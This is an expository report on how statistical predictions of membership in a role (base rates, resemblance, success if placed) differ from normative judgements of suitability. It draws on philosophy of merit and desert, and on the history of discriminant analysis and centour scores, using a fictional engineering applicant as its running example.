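# Predicting what a person is likely to be and judging what a person is suited to be

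## The two questions and the parts of a prediction system

Banks, employers, courts and universities use statistical models to predict whether a borrower will repay, whether a prisoner will reoffend after release, or how well an applicant will do in a degree. The model produces a probability or a score, but the institution still has to decide who gets the loan or the place. To do that it needs a standard, meaning the criteria, weights and minimum levels by which a person counts as suited. The same person can rate high on probability and low on suitability, or the reverse, and people who want a judgement of suitability can easily end up with an estimate of probability instead.

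Suppose a foundation that pays for engineering degrees has a file on Haruka, a school-leaver in Japan who is strong in maths and physics and builds radios at the weekend. In 2025 women were 18 per cent of the students in Japan's engineering faculties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Aims to Double Female Engineering Students by 2040* (2026). That figure gives only a rough idea of a woman's odds of studying engineering, but if as many women as men went to university, a woman student would be a little over a fifth as likely as a man to be studying it. Haruka's interests improve her odds, though perhaps by less than one would expect. The OECD's *What are the gender differences and the labour market outcomes* reports that girls are less likely than boys to picture themselves in science and engineering careers, even in countries where they outperform boys in science. Someone predicting Haruka's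 future job might sensibly bet against engineering, while still judging from her maths, physics and radio-building that she has the makings of an engineer.

Differences in ability do little to explain the odds against her. Reuters' *‘Loss for the nation’* reported that Japan ranked last among wealthy nations for women's representation in science and technology, although its girls scored second-highest in the world in maths and third-highest in science. *Student performance in PISA 2025*, the OECD's report on its international tests of 15-year-olds, found almost no average gap between the sexes in science. Among the highest achievers, boys led by 10 points, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Reuters also spoke to a third-year student at a leading engineering university who wants a career in research but fears that having children would cut it short. A forecast that she will leave research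 could prove accurate, and an employer might learn more from it about working conditions than about her.

### Four questions about one person

"Is she an engineer?" and "is she suited to be one?" divide further, into four questions.

| Question about Haruka | Term | What an answer needs | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is she, or will she become, an engineer? | Membership probability | Facts, including how common engineers are among people like her | Probably not |
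| Do her features match those of engineers? | Resemblance | Facts about her and about engineers | Yes, closely |
| Would she do well as an engineer if she got the chance? | Success if placed | Facts, once someone has fixed what "well" means | Probably |
| Should the foundation fund her? | Suitability judgement | Facts and a standard | Yes, if the standard is interest and ability |

Membership probability and resemblance are easy to confuse, because people who resemble engineers often are engineers. They differ because membership probability also depends on the base rate, the share of a population that belongs to a group. In the classic demonstration, from *On the Psychology of Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1973) described a student, Tom W., as intelligent but uncreative, fond of order, given to corny puns and not much interested in other people. Sixty-five people ranked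 nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. Another 114 people, all psychology graduate students, ranked the same fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A third group of 69, who never saw the description, estimated the share of all graduate students in each field.

The likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the guessed base rates. More than 95 per cent of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, although the average guesses put 7 per cent of students in computer science and 20 per cent in humanities and education. A very informative description could have justified that judgment despite the base rates, but the sketch was supposedly based on projective personality tests, which the same students expected to yield a correct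 first choice only 23 per cent of the time.

In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told participants the base rate. One group learned that a set of 100 descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other learned the reverse. Without a description, both groups correctly gave the probability that a man drawn from the set was an engineer as 30 or 70 per cent, respectively. With descriptions, their estimates averaged 50 and 55 per cent. Even when the description was written to give no clue to the man's profession, the median estimate in both groups was 50 per cent.

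These participants were asked how likely a person was to belong to a group, but they judged how much the person resembled its members. The correction was to include the base rate. With Haruka, the risk is the opposite error of using the base rate for membership to judge suitability. The scarcity of women among Japanese engineers belongs in any estimate of whether she will become an engineer, but it is a poor guide to whether she would be good at it. The relevant base rate for that question is the share of people who do well among those who get the chance.

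Base rates also change. In the EU, women held 32 per cent of science and engineering professional jobs in 2022, while girls made up 44 per cent of the 15-year-olds who expected to hold one, up from 35 per cent in 2015, according to the OECD's *Gender gaps in educational attainment and outcomes remain*. The chapter also describes how the gap can persist because girls avoid fields that seem to be for boys, and their absence strengthens that impression. A forecast based on today's workforce includes the effects of this process.

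### Why a forecast is relevant but never enough

Three of the four questions are about what is or would be the case, and the last is about what someone ought to do. Philosophers trace the gap between them to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. Other readers find a narrower claim about how people first come to recognise virtue and vice. Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought* (2011), treats the point as one of logic. The conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain what its premises lack, so a conclusion with an "ought" needs a premise with one. The logician Arthur Prior showed that this is not strictly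 true, but in the exceptions the "ought" makes no difference to whether the argument is valid. For example, "Haruka will not become an engineer" entails that either she will not become an engineer or the foundation ought to reject her, but any other claim could replace the one about the foundation. Pigden's revised rule excludes only conclusions in which the "ought" cannot be replaced this way.

A forecast therefore can't settle whom to fund without a premise about who ought to be funded. If Haruka would probably do well as an engineer, and the foundation ought to fund people who would probably do well, then it ought to fund her. If the money ought to go to the poorest applicants instead, the forecast of success is irrelevant and her family's income matters. Hume's account of motivation is similar. On his account, people learn the means to their ends by reasoning, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia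 of Philosophy puts his view, knowing that one thing causes another never concerns someone indifferent to both.

Even if "suited to engineering" meant "would do well at it", somebody would still have to say what doing well consists of and how much of it is enough before a forecast could settle whether Haruka is suited to it. Pigden grants that some arguments work through the meanings of words, as when "Fritz has no wife" follows from "Fritz is a bachelor". The argument from Haruka's forecast could work the same way, but only because the definition would contain the standard.

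### The parts of a prediction system

Some automation involves no prediction. An employer can write down the minimum qualifications for a job and have software reject everyone who lacks them. A prediction system instead takes its rule from records of past cases. The foundation, for example, might collect records on everyone who left school in Haruka's region fifteen years ago.

The features are the recorded facts about each person: marks, school subjects, home district and sex. The system can't use anything the form has no field for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, gives an example from a programme that assigned carers to people with illnesses. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. Haruka's radios will count only if the form asks about hobbies.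 Otherwise the system will judge how closely she resembles engineers only from what the form did record.

Each record also carries a label, the outcome the model predicts, and the choice of label largely decides which of the four questions the system answers. With "became an engineer" as the label, the model estimates membership probability. With "chosen by the foundation's committee", it forecasts what past committee members would have decided, which can be mistaken for a judgement of suitability. "Did well as an engineer" comes closest to success if placed, although the foundation can know it only for people who became engineers. Even a sensible label is usually a proxy, something available that stands in for what matters. The *When is automated decision making legitimate?* chapter points out that a college that ranked applicants by predicted grades would favour people who take easy classes,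 and that admissions officers also want students with varied interests who will contribute to the community.

Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this choice. Suppose the records include 500 women and 500 men with marks and interests like Haruka's. Of these, 100 women and 300 men became engineers, and nine in ten of the engineers of either sex did well. A model that predicts who became an engineer will give Haruka a probability of about 0.2 and a man with the same file 0.6. A model that predicts who did well, built from the records of the engineers alone, will give both of them 0.9. (The 100 women who went into engineering may have been unusually determined, so the 0.9 carries over to Haruka only on an assumption.)

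Training turns records into a model. An algorithm repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the labels and adjusts the weights on the features to reduce the error. In a traditional admissions process, people argue about how much achievement, character or hardship should count. With a trained model, as *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes it, people argue mostly about the target, and the weights are then set to whatever makes the predictions most accurate. The chapter describes this as a real gain, because an explicit target exposes aims that committees often leave vague. The drawback is that one label must cover need, character and everything else the institution cares about. If the label is "became an engineer", marking Haruka down for being a woman will make the predictions more accurate, although nobody at the foundation argued for doing so. Deleting the column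 for sex may not help much, since school subjects and other features can carry some of the same information.

The trained model then produces a score for each new person. Some scores are binary, such as high or low risk, and others run along a scale from 0 to 1. When a phone checks whether a face belongs to its owner, the answer is immediately right or wrong. Scores for future events are harder to check against one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a score of 0.7 for reoffending can be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, whatever any one of them does. Haruka's 0.2 likewise describes a group of people with files like hers. The number doesn't show which label the model was trained to predict, so an official can read a low chance of becoming an engineer as a low aptitude for engineering.

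A decision rule turns the score into an action, for instance by funding everyone above 0.5 or the fifty highest scorers. Choosing a rule requires a judgment about what ought to be done, even if no one notices making it. If the foundation applies a cut-off of 0.5 to the probability of becoming an engineer, it turns Haruka away and funds her male counterpart. In effect, it adopts the standard that money should go to people who were likely to become engineers anyway, which fits poorly with its purpose of creating engineers. A rule also does not have to follow differences in probability. Airport security scans everyone's bags although passengers do not pose equal risks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this as a case where people think it fair to ignore a real difference.

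Evaluation comes last. The developers set aside some past records, run the model on them and calculate the hit rate, which is the share of predictions that match the labels. In the invented records, predicting "engineer" for every man and "not an engineer" for every woman gives a hit rate of 70 per cent. Predicting "engineer" for all thousand people, on the ground that they are all suited to the work, gives 40 per cent. The rule that sorts by sex scores higher because the test compares predictions with what people became. It would score higher even if all thousand would have made good engineers.

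A language model can combine these stages in a single exchange. The user sees no label or cut-off, and only the wording of their request shows whether they want a forecast or a decision. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six language models pairs of candidates with identical qualifications and asked both who was likely to be picked and who should be picked. Some models often gave different answers to the two questions, while GPT-5.5 mostly treated the candidates as equal in both cases.

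## What it means to be suited to a role

Suppose the foundation did fund Haruka, and a few years later she applies for a job testing circuits at a firm that makes hearing aids. Whether she is suited to it depends on her, on the job and on the standard the firm applies. When people talk of merit without mentioning a role, they usually have one in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) gives the example of someone interrupting a discussion of great baseball players to ask whether Albert Einstein was meritorious, to which the right answer is no.

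Roles can change too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* describes a production line with four workstations, which require heavy lifting, quick thinking, dexterity and attention to detail. If each worker stays at one station, the factory needs specialists. If workers rotate every few weeks, it needs people who can learn several skills. If they follow each product down the line, it needs people who switch easily between tasks. A rule of hiring the best qualified people doesn't determine which arrangement the factory should use, but the arrangement affects who is best qualified.

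The standard includes weights and minimum levels, and changing these can change who is judged suited to the role even when the forecasts stay the same. Suppose the firm expects Haruka to score 9 out of 10 for circuit work and 5 for record-keeping, and another applicant, Kenji, to score 6 and 7. With equal weights, Haruka leads by 7 to 6.5. If record-keeping counts for two-thirds of the total, Kenji leads by about 6.7 to 6.3. If the firm requires at least 6 for record-keeping, Haruka is ruled out whatever the weights.

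Haruka may also be able to do the job but not want it. An employer might care about her aims only because she could leave, but a careers adviser would care about them for her sake. Philosophers disagree over whether a person's commitments also affect which opportunities they have. According to *Equality of Opportunity*, Parekh argues that a job is not a real opportunity for an Orthodox Jew who would have to take off his yarmulke to do it. Brian Barry replies that a person's range of opportunities is objective and does not depend on their values. Even if Barry is right, a job can be open to someone but suit them badly.

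### Suitability as a forecast

All this might still come down to prediction. To assess an applicant's qualifications, wrote Sher (1987), in *Predicting Performance*, one must predict how well the applicant would perform if chosen and compare that with how well the rivals would do. Someone who thinks that this is all there is to suitability can put it in a formula. The firm should choose the applicant with the highest

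E[u(Y) | x, placed]

Here x is what the firm knows about the applicant, Y is performance, and u is the value the firm sets on each level of performance. E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The condition "placed" means we assume the applicant gets the job, so their chance of getting it doesn't affect the forecast of success.

If Y has several parts, such as circuit work and record-keeping, u contains their weights, and a minimum level is represented by a steep drop in u below that level. u also reflects the firm's attitude to risk. Suppose Kenji is certain to perform at 70 on a scale of 100, while Haruka has an even chance of 50 or 100. If value rises in proportion to performance, Haruka is the better choice, with an average of 75. If everything above 60 is equally good and everything below it is worthless, the firm should hire Kenji.

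Durlauf (2026), in *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*, develops a version of this view for college admissions. He defines merit as a person's comparative contribution to the decision-maker's objectives, then asks how a planner should assign two students to two colleges. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the more skilled student would graduate with a skill level of 90 from the better college and 80 from the other, while the less skilled student would reach 70 and 50. A planner who wants the single most outstanding graduate should send the more skilled student to the better college. A planner who wants the best outcome for the less skilled student should do the reverse, and so should one who only wants the highest total, since 80 + 70 is more than 90 + 50.

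The last case shows that the formula is incomplete. The more skilled student would do better at the better college, by 90 to 70, so a college that looked only at expected performance would admit her. But the place would add 10 points to her skills and 20 to the other student's. To maximise the total, the planner has to compare these gains, and so must forecast how each student would do with and without the place. Economists call student skill and college quality complements if the more skilled student gains more from the better college, and substitutes if she gains less. Durlauf treats which of these holds as an empirical question, so the conventional rule of sending the best students to the best colleges may or may not be efficient.

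He also accepts that some kinds of merit depend on what a person has already done. Performance in the competition settles who merits the title of world chess champion, so nobody needs to predict how the winner will play next year.

Even when all the consequences are known, somebody has to choose u. Durlauf offers his models as an answer to the economist Amartya Sen, who called merit "essentially underdefined" until someone specifies the objectives. The models show what follows from each objective, but they assume a planner who already has one, and Durlauf leaves aside how such rules become policy. In practice, the employer or college usually chooses the objective, within legal limits. When a trained model is used, whoever picks the label it learns to predict makes much of that choice.

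A defender of the reduction can reply that u could also include any further consideration, such as fairness or Haruka's own aims. That makes the view very hard to refute. It also makes the whole standard depend on u, and we cannot learn what u ought to be from any amount of performance data.

### When customers are prejudiced

*Merit and Reaction Qualifications* (Wisniewska, 2024) describes a hypothetical shoe shop owner choosing between a black applicant and a white one in an area where most customers are racially prejudiced. The owner does not share the prejudice but knows that the white applicant would sell more shoes. Real employers and officials have used the same reasoning. *Reaction qualifications and paternalism* (Midtgaard, 2024) quotes a spokesman who defended a 1953 vote to ban racially integrated baseball from a city. He said the team's patrons "would rather have an all-white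 team".

If Y is sales, the formula favours the white applicant. To discuss whether he is really better qualified, philosophers use terms from Alan Wertheimer's *Jobs, qualifications, and preferences* (1983). Wisniewska explains that technical qualifications are skills people acquire through study, training or experience. Reaction qualifications depend on how customers and others respond to a worker. Many are harmless. A comedy club, for example, could hardly ignore whether audiences find an act funny.

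Midtgaard distinguishes between counting no reaction qualifications, all of them, and some of them. Counting none would leave the comedy club with little basis for judging applicants. Other principles can outweigh merit, so counting them all is less callous than it sounds. The shop owner could accept that the white applicant is better qualified and still have a duty not to hire on that basis.

Ronald Dworkin once held that if black skin helped a doctor do a particular job better, it was to that extent merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later withdrew this view. He wrote that height may help a student contribute to a university's goals on the basketball court, but nobody counts it as a virtue or a merit. In the encyclopedia's own example, Daryl is faster, more careful and more skilled than John, but would make fewer widgets at a particular factory because it is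 full of racists. On the encyclopedia's account, Daryl still has more merit, and people who would hire John for the sake of output should admit that they are passing over the better candidate. The formula can't capture this distinction if Y is output, because it uses only the number of widgets and not the reason for it.

Most of the philosophers Wisniewska discusses would count some reactions and exclude others. David Miller and Shlomi Segall exclude those that come from prejudice. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if customers ought not to choose a salesperson by race, an employer ought not to do it for them, since that would unfairly disadvantage some applicants. Andrew Mason combines the two approaches. He would normally disregard a reaction if it reflects a culpable failure to see applicants as moral equals or expresses something objectionable. He would also disregard it if counting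 it would treat applicants unfairly or worsen existing disadvantages.

Wisniewska objects that these tests exclude too much. She imagines a record label choosing between two equally talented singers, one of whom is better looking and will therefore sell more records. Mason's conditions would probably forbid the label from considering looks. Wisniewska agrees that the standard is unjust, but thinks that looks are part of an entertainer's job as things stand, whereas race is not part of selling shoes. Her argument depends on the difference between doing a job well and serving the employer's ends in some other way. For example, a skilled blackmailer might make many sales without being better qualified as a salesperson.

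She decides what belongs to a job by looking first at widely held ideas of what it involves, because applicants need to know what to prepare for. A hospital that judged nurses on how well they play Chopin would fail this test. She then excludes anything that would violate a community's norms against discrimination, since popular ideas of a job can be prejudiced. This works well for the shoe shop, but the second test depends so heavily on the community's norms that it would give applicants little protection where most people accepted segregation.

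These writers disagree about which sales should count in an applicant's favour, not about how many shoes either applicant would sell, so a better forecast would not settle their disagreement.

### Deserving a job

What someone deserves usually depends on what they have already done, and a job applicant has not yet done the work. Yet many people think that the best applicant deserves the job and has a complaint if someone else gets it. Miller, in *In Defence of Desert*, argues that desert should rest on what people intentionally do. Usain Bolt deserved a gold medal for running 100 metres in 9.69 seconds, and we can judge that without working out how much he owed to his genes.

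Sher holds that the real basis of an applicant's desert is potential future performance. He argues that when employers hire the people who will perform best, they take seriously what applicants can do through their own actions, and so treat them as agents instead of "mere recipients of largesse". Miller's earlier article *Deserving jobs* (1992) also bases desert on future work. According to Durlauf, Miller's natural ground for deserving a job is that one candidate would be more productive than another. If Sher and Miller are right, desert is no obstacle to reducing judgments of suitability to predictions, because an employer can use a forecast of performance to identify who deserves the job.

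Carey rejects both arguments in *Justice in Hiring* (2024). He replies to Sher that an employer can respect what people have made of themselves by recognising that they are good enough for the job. He adds that respect for agency should extend to what the job would enable each applicant to do in future. As Carey presents it, Miller's argument is that hiring by merit keeps pay in line with the value of the work. Carey replies that an employer could hire someone less qualified and pay them less, and their pay would still match the value of their work. Keeping pay in line with the work may also matter less than another applicant's need to afford healthcare.

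Effort does not give the best-qualified applicant a claim to the job either. Carey, following Segall, points out that the best qualified may not have worked hardest. If applicants complain that they expected the best to win, the employer can announce different rules in advance. In *Should the best qualified be appointed?*, Segall argues that the claim is groundless, though he still supports a ban on discrimination. Carey's reply to Miller seems sound, since pay can be fair whoever gets the job. His reply to Sher is less complete, because an applicant who would have done the most good but loses to someone merely adequate can still object that the difference her work would have made was given no weight.

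Carey proposes that employers set a minimum level of qualification and then, in most cases, choose by lottery among the applicants who meet it. Jobs bring skills, company and recognition as well as money, so every applicant has a strong interest in having a chance at one. The minimum should be set where that interest outweighs the extra risk of hiring the applicant. Above it, the employer may not choose someone merely for being more qualified, although other moral reasons, such as a group's unjust exclusion from the profession, can still count.

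Employers might object that they can't measure competence exactly, so Carey would raise the minimum to allow for error. They might also object that rivals will hire better people, so he would regulate a whole sector at once. He makes an exception for jobs such as heart surgery, where a small difference in skill may lead to deaths, but doubts that the same is true of mortgage brokers.

The lottery is a harder case for the reduction than prejudice or desert. Suppose three applicants clear the minimum, with expected values of 80, 78 and 76. Drawing lots among them gives the firm an expected value of 78, which is less than the 80 it would expect from hiring the first. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so no way of valuing performance could make the lottery better than hiring the top candidate. Someone who thinks the firm owes all three a chance must therefore believe that applicants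 have claims that do not depend on how well they would perform.

### When the name of a role contains an ideal

So far, this report has used "engineer" and "salesperson" as plain descriptions and taken the standard from elsewhere. But some role names may contain their own standard. *Dual character concepts and the normative dimension of conceptual representation* (Knobe, Prasada and Newman, 2013) reports five experiments on concepts that people seem to apply in two ways, by concrete features and by the abstract values those features serve. When something had the features but did not fulfil the values, participants judged it a member of the category in one sense but not in another.

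Knobe and colleagues tested concepts including scientist, teacher, mother and criminal. Someone who runs experiments and publishes papers but has no interest in finding out what is true is a scientist by occupation, though people might also say that he is not really a scientist at all. A later paper, *Jack is a True Scientist*, describes the ideal behind this second judgement as a commitment to fulfilling certain idealised functions.

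Not everyone accepts that such concepts form a special class. Phillips and Plunkett (2023) ran three further studies and concluded that more general features of language use probably explain the evidence better. Keiser argues in *Dual Character Concept Terms* that the words simply have two related meanings, and cites French and Spanish, which mark the difference. The sides disagree about where the ideal comes from, but all can agree that people understand "is she a scientist?" in two ways.

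A model trained on job titles can predict only whether someone is employed as, say, a scientist. Calling someone a scientist can also mean that they are committed to finding the truth. That is closer to a judgement of suitability but not the same, since a person can be wholly committed to the truth and hopeless at running a laboratory. An official who asks a system whether someone is "really" a teacher could therefore be asking whether they are employed as one, devoted to teaching, or fit for a particular post.

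### Where the questions separate and where they coincide

Once someone has fixed a standard, likelihood and suitability can combine in four ways.

| | Suited | Unsuited |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to hold the role | A deputy who has run a school well for a year and is the favourite to become its head | A factory owner's son who will inherit the manager's job and cannot manage people |
| Unlikely to hold the role | Haruka at 17, as a future engineer | A man with shaky hands and no medical training, as a surgeon |

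In the top-left and bottom-right cells, a prediction of who will hold the role happens to give the right verdict on suitability. If most of the cases in a set of records fall into those two cells, a model can appear to judge suitability well when it is only predicting who will hold the role. Haruka and the owner's son, in the other two cells, both show the difference, because the prediction gives the wrong verdict for each of them.

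Sometimes the two questions coincide. If a licence goes to everyone who scores at least 60 in a fixed exam, and that score is the only standard for the licence, then the probability that Haruka will pass is also the probability that she will meet the standard. A chess title works in a similar way. China's imperial examinations, which began under the Sui dynasty (581–618), partly replaced family influence with a single test as the route into the state bureaucracy. For a candidate whose post depended on the test alone, predicting the result meant predicting whether he would qualify. But even perfect predictions of the results would not have shown whether the test picked out people who would govern well.

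## Membership, resemblance and success as three statistics

American psychologists had to separate these questions around 1950, when they began using statistics to turn test scores into careers advice. A student told he was at the 63rd percentile for mechanical aptitude knew how he compared with other test-takers, but not which course to take. A counsellor could estimate how well he would do on each course, or find the course whose students had scores most like his, but these two methods can favour different courses.

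*Phillip Justin Rulon* (Carroll, 1969) retells a fable in which Rulon, a specialist in educational measurement at Harvard, made the point. A Hexagon is deciding whether to join the Circles or the Squares. He consults a Relentless Psychologist, who has already tested both groups. The psychologist tests him, works out some correlations and tells him he can be an outstanding Circle or a middling Square, which the psychologist thinks settles the matter. An Inveterate Statistician then applies a discriminant function and finds that the Hexagon is far closer to a Square than to a Circle. The Hexagon is delighted, since he can become a Square by rubbing off two corners.

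Rulon concluded that each technique gives information the other doesn't. Each adviser also relies on a standard that the tests did not supply. The psychologist assumes that excelling in one group is better than being average in another, and the statistician assumes that people belong with those who are like them.

### Regression and discriminant analysis

The psychologist in the fable used regression. A school that wants to do the same takes the records of everyone on one course, say carpentry, and finds the weights that best predict their grades from the test scores they had before they started:

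predicted grade = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

It then does the same for each other course. If the outcome is pass or fail instead of a grade, a similar calculation gives P(S | G, x), the probability of success S for a person with scores x in group G. This estimates the person's chance of success if placed in the group, using only data from people who were in it.

Discriminant analysis takes all the groups together and ignores how well anyone did. It finds a weighted sum of the test scores that separates the groups as much as possible. Maurice Tatsuoka explains the method in a chapter of Bentler, Lettieri and Austin's *Data Analysis Strategies and Designs for Substance Abuse Research* (1976), using two groups and two personality scores. One group averages 7.0 and 6.8 on the two scores, and the other averages 5.0 and 4.5. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 put the group averages about 3.0 points apart, while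 weights of 0.96 and 0.29 put them only 2.6 apart. Because the weighted scores may also vary widely within each group, the analysis uses the weights that give the largest ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. It can then find further weighted sums, each uncorrelated with those before it. The number of these sums, or factors, can't exceed the number of tests and is always less than the number of groups.

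The statistician Ronald Fisher devised two-group discriminant analysis in the 1930s to assign an iris to one of two species. Joseph Bryan, a student of Rulon's, extended it to any number of groups in his 1950 thesis, and C. R. Rao independently did much the same. In *A Simplified Procedure for Multiple Discriminant Analysis*, Saunders (1952) credited Bryan with the first feasible solution and described the aim as finding which group a new person "most closely resembles".

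In *Application of the Multiple Discriminant Function to Data from the Airman Classification Battery* (1952), Rulon, Bryan and their colleague David Tiedeman applied the method to 6,105 US Air Force airmen who had completed training in one of eight specialties. Each man had 17 test scores, but two weighted sums of these held nearly all the information that separated the specialties. The researchers took one sum to represent mechanical ability and the other intellectual ability. They thought the results would have been useful for guiding recruits if the eight groups had not overlapped so much. Because of the overlap, a recruit could resemble the men in several specialties.

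### How a centour score measures resemblance

With two factors, each airman becomes a point on a plane and each specialty a cloud of points around its own average. The closer a recruit is to the middle of a cloud, the more he resembles that group. Ordinary distance would be misleading, because some clouds are long and thin. A recruit could be some way from the middle along the length of such a cloud and still be typical, while the same distance across it would make him very unusual. The remedy is the Mahalanobis distance D, which allows for the cloud's shape:

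D² = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the person's position, m is the group's average, and C is a table showing how much the group's scores vary and how they vary together. All the points with the same D form an ellipse around the average. Tiedeman and his colleagues converted D into a centour score, which is the percentage of the group's members who lie outside the ellipse that passes through the person:

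centour score = 100 · P(χ² > D²)

χ² stands for the chi-square distribution, which D² follows if the group's scores are normally distributed. Tiedeman and colleagues found this assumption reasonable with one exception. With two factors the formula becomes 100 · exp(−D²/2). A person exactly at the group's average scores 100, someone on the ellipse that encloses half the group scores 50, and someone at a distance of 2 scores about 14.

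The formula contains no base rate, so the size of a specialty makes no difference to a recruit's score.

### Fred's eight scores

Twenty years later, few counsellors knew about centour scores. In *Converting Test Data to Counseling Information*, Prediger (1971) tried to introduce them to schools as "similarity scores". His data came from 1,584 students who entered a vocational high school near Toledo, Ohio, between 1966 and 1968. He explained the method with an imaginary boy, Fred Cartesian, who is choosing a course. Fred scores 87 for horticulture, 41 for carpentry, 28 for commercial art, 26 for auto body work, 25 for distributive education, 14 for auto mechanics, 3 for radio and TV repair, and 1 for data processing.

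The 3 means that only about 3 per cent of the radio and TV students have scores less typical of that group than Fred's. It is not his chance of becoming a radio repairer, or of being any good at it. The manual for one statistics package, Unistat's *Multiple Discriminant Analysis*, presents the same chi-square figure as the probability that a case is a member of the group. That label is wrong, because Fred's figures for the eight courses add up to 225, and the probabilities of belonging to eight separate courses can't add up to more than 100 per cent. *Linear Discriminant Analysis for Prediction of Group Membership*, a tutorial for psychologists, uses "typicality probability" for resemblance and "posterior probability" for membership.

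Membership probability brings in the base rate p(G):

P(G | x) = p(G) · f(x | G) / Σ p(H) · f(x | H)

f(x | G) is how common the scores x are among members of G, and the sum on the bottom runs over every group H that the person might belong to. Since the bottom is the same for all the groups, the course notes in Penn State's *Discriminant Analysis* tell students to assign each person to the group with the largest product of base rate and f(x | G).

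If the eight courses were equally large and equally spread out, and Fred's centour scores were based on two factors, we could convert the scores into membership probabilities by dividing each by their sum, 225. Horticulture would get 39 per cent, carpentry 18 per cent, and radio and TV repair about 1 per cent. But if carpentry had three times as many students as horticulture, its score of 41 would be weighted to 123, against 87 for horticulture. Fred would then be more likely to be in carpentry, even though he still resembled the horticulture students much more. If he had the same centour score in two groups of equal size but different spread, he would be more likely to belong to the tighter one, because its members are packed more densely around him.

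Membership probabilities are also relative. Prediger points out that a student who is equally similar to five groups of equal size gets a probability of 0.20 for each, whether his similarity scores are all 99 or all 1. He also imagines a student who is far from every group but closest to horticulture. That student could get a higher probability for horticulture than Fred does, and a counsellor who saw only the probability would think the student was well suited to it.

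Prediger therefore preferred similarity scores for counselling and membership probabilities for allocating people to places, where the aim is a high hit rate. An employer that has to place everyone usually wants good performance across all the jobs instead. Thorndike, writing on personnel classification, notes that this requires predicting success in different jobs in comparable units. A predicted B in carpentry may represent a very different achievement from a predicted B in stenography.

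### An engineer or a nurse

Suppose, with a new set of invented numbers, that Haruka's school adviser is comparing only engineering and nursing. Thirty per cent of engineers and 5 per cent of nurses have a test profile like hers, and these rates are the same for men and women. In her region, 2 per cent of women are engineers and 18 per cent are nurses, while 15 per cent of men are engineers and 1 per cent are nurses.

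A population of 10,000 women includes 200 engineers and 1,800 nurses. Sixty of the engineers and 90 of the nurses have Haruka's profile, so the probability that a woman with this profile is an engineer rather than a nurse is 60 out of 150, or 40 per cent. Among 10,000 men, 450 engineers and 5 nurses have the profile, so the probability is 99 per cent. If the two jobs were equally common, the probability would be 86 per cent for both sexes.

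The 40 per cent is Haruka's membership probability, while the 86 per cent reflects only her resemblance to engineers.

Neither figure shows how well she would do. Tatsuoka had tried to put everything into one number in his Harvard thesis of 1956, by multiplying the probability of membership by the probability of success:

P(G | x) · P(S | G, x) = P(G and S | x)

The result is the probability that a person will both belong to the group and succeed in it. Suppose people with Haruka's profile, whatever their sex, have a 0.8 chance of succeeding in engineering and a 0.6 chance in nursing.

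| | Engineering | Nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members with this profile, f(x given G) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Membership probability with equal base rates | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Success if placed | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Membership probability, woman | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Joint index, woman | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Membership probability, man | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Joint index, man | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Haruka resembles engineers more than nurses and would probably do better as an engineer, yet the joint index ranks nursing first because so few women in her region are engineers. If their share rose from 2 to 2.5 per cent, engineering would lead by 0.36 to 0.33, although nothing about Haruka would have changed.

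The index is a sound forecast. A ministry could use it to estimate how many successful nurses and engineers to expect from students like her. But it makes poor advice, because it gives engineering a lower score on the grounds that she is unlikely to become an engineer. An adviser needs the success estimate on its own.

Setting the base rates equal would help Haruka, since engineering would then lead by 0.69 to 0.09, but it would not help a student who was unlike most engineers and would still make a good one. If that student's membership probabilities with equal base rates were 0.2 for engineering and 0.8 for nursing, and her chances of success were 0.9 and 0.5, nursing would still lead on the index, by 0.40 to 0.18.

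Prediger saw promise in the index for placement but not much for guidance. He objected that students could no longer decide for themselves how much similarity and success should count, and he compared the index to a single measure combining height and weight.

### Why resemblance is not suitability

Even with the base rate removed, resemblance does not necessarily measure suitability. Haruka's resemblance to engineers comes from things that engineers need, but the formula does not require that. Prediger warns that a school could calculate similarity scores from entirely irrelevant variables. Discriminant analysis removes measures on which the groups do not differ, but groups can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the work. If carpentry students happened to be taller than the others, height would help to identify them, and a short student would look less like a carpenter.

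Members of a group can also share weaknesses. Fred resembles the horticulture students partly because he has strong artistic interests, but also because, like them, he has relatively low mechanical reasoning and little interest in science. Prediger repeats J. W. French's warning from the 1950s that if a college's engineering students are weak in maths, or its business students can't spell, similarity scores may steer more students with the same weaknesses towards those courses.

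A strength can lower a student's score. Because D² depends only on how far someone is from the average, a student two standard deviations above the engineers' average in maths, and otherwise typical of them, gets the same centour score as one who is two below, about 14. A standard for engineers would set a minimum in maths and would be unlikely to set a maximum, but a centour score is highest at the group's average.

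Success estimates avoid these problems because they are higher for people with the traits that went with good results on the course. At the Toledo school, students' earlier grades were the best single predictor of their vocational grades in all 12 programme areas. The correlation ranged from 0.30 in carpentry to 0.70 in advanced stenography, with a median of about 0.45. Adding the next most useful measure raised the median only to about 0.49. These correlations are modest, and the pattern may explain why Prediger didn't want to begin with success. If earlier grades predict success everywhere, strong students will tend to look promising on every course and weak students on none, which doesn't help either group much in choosing.

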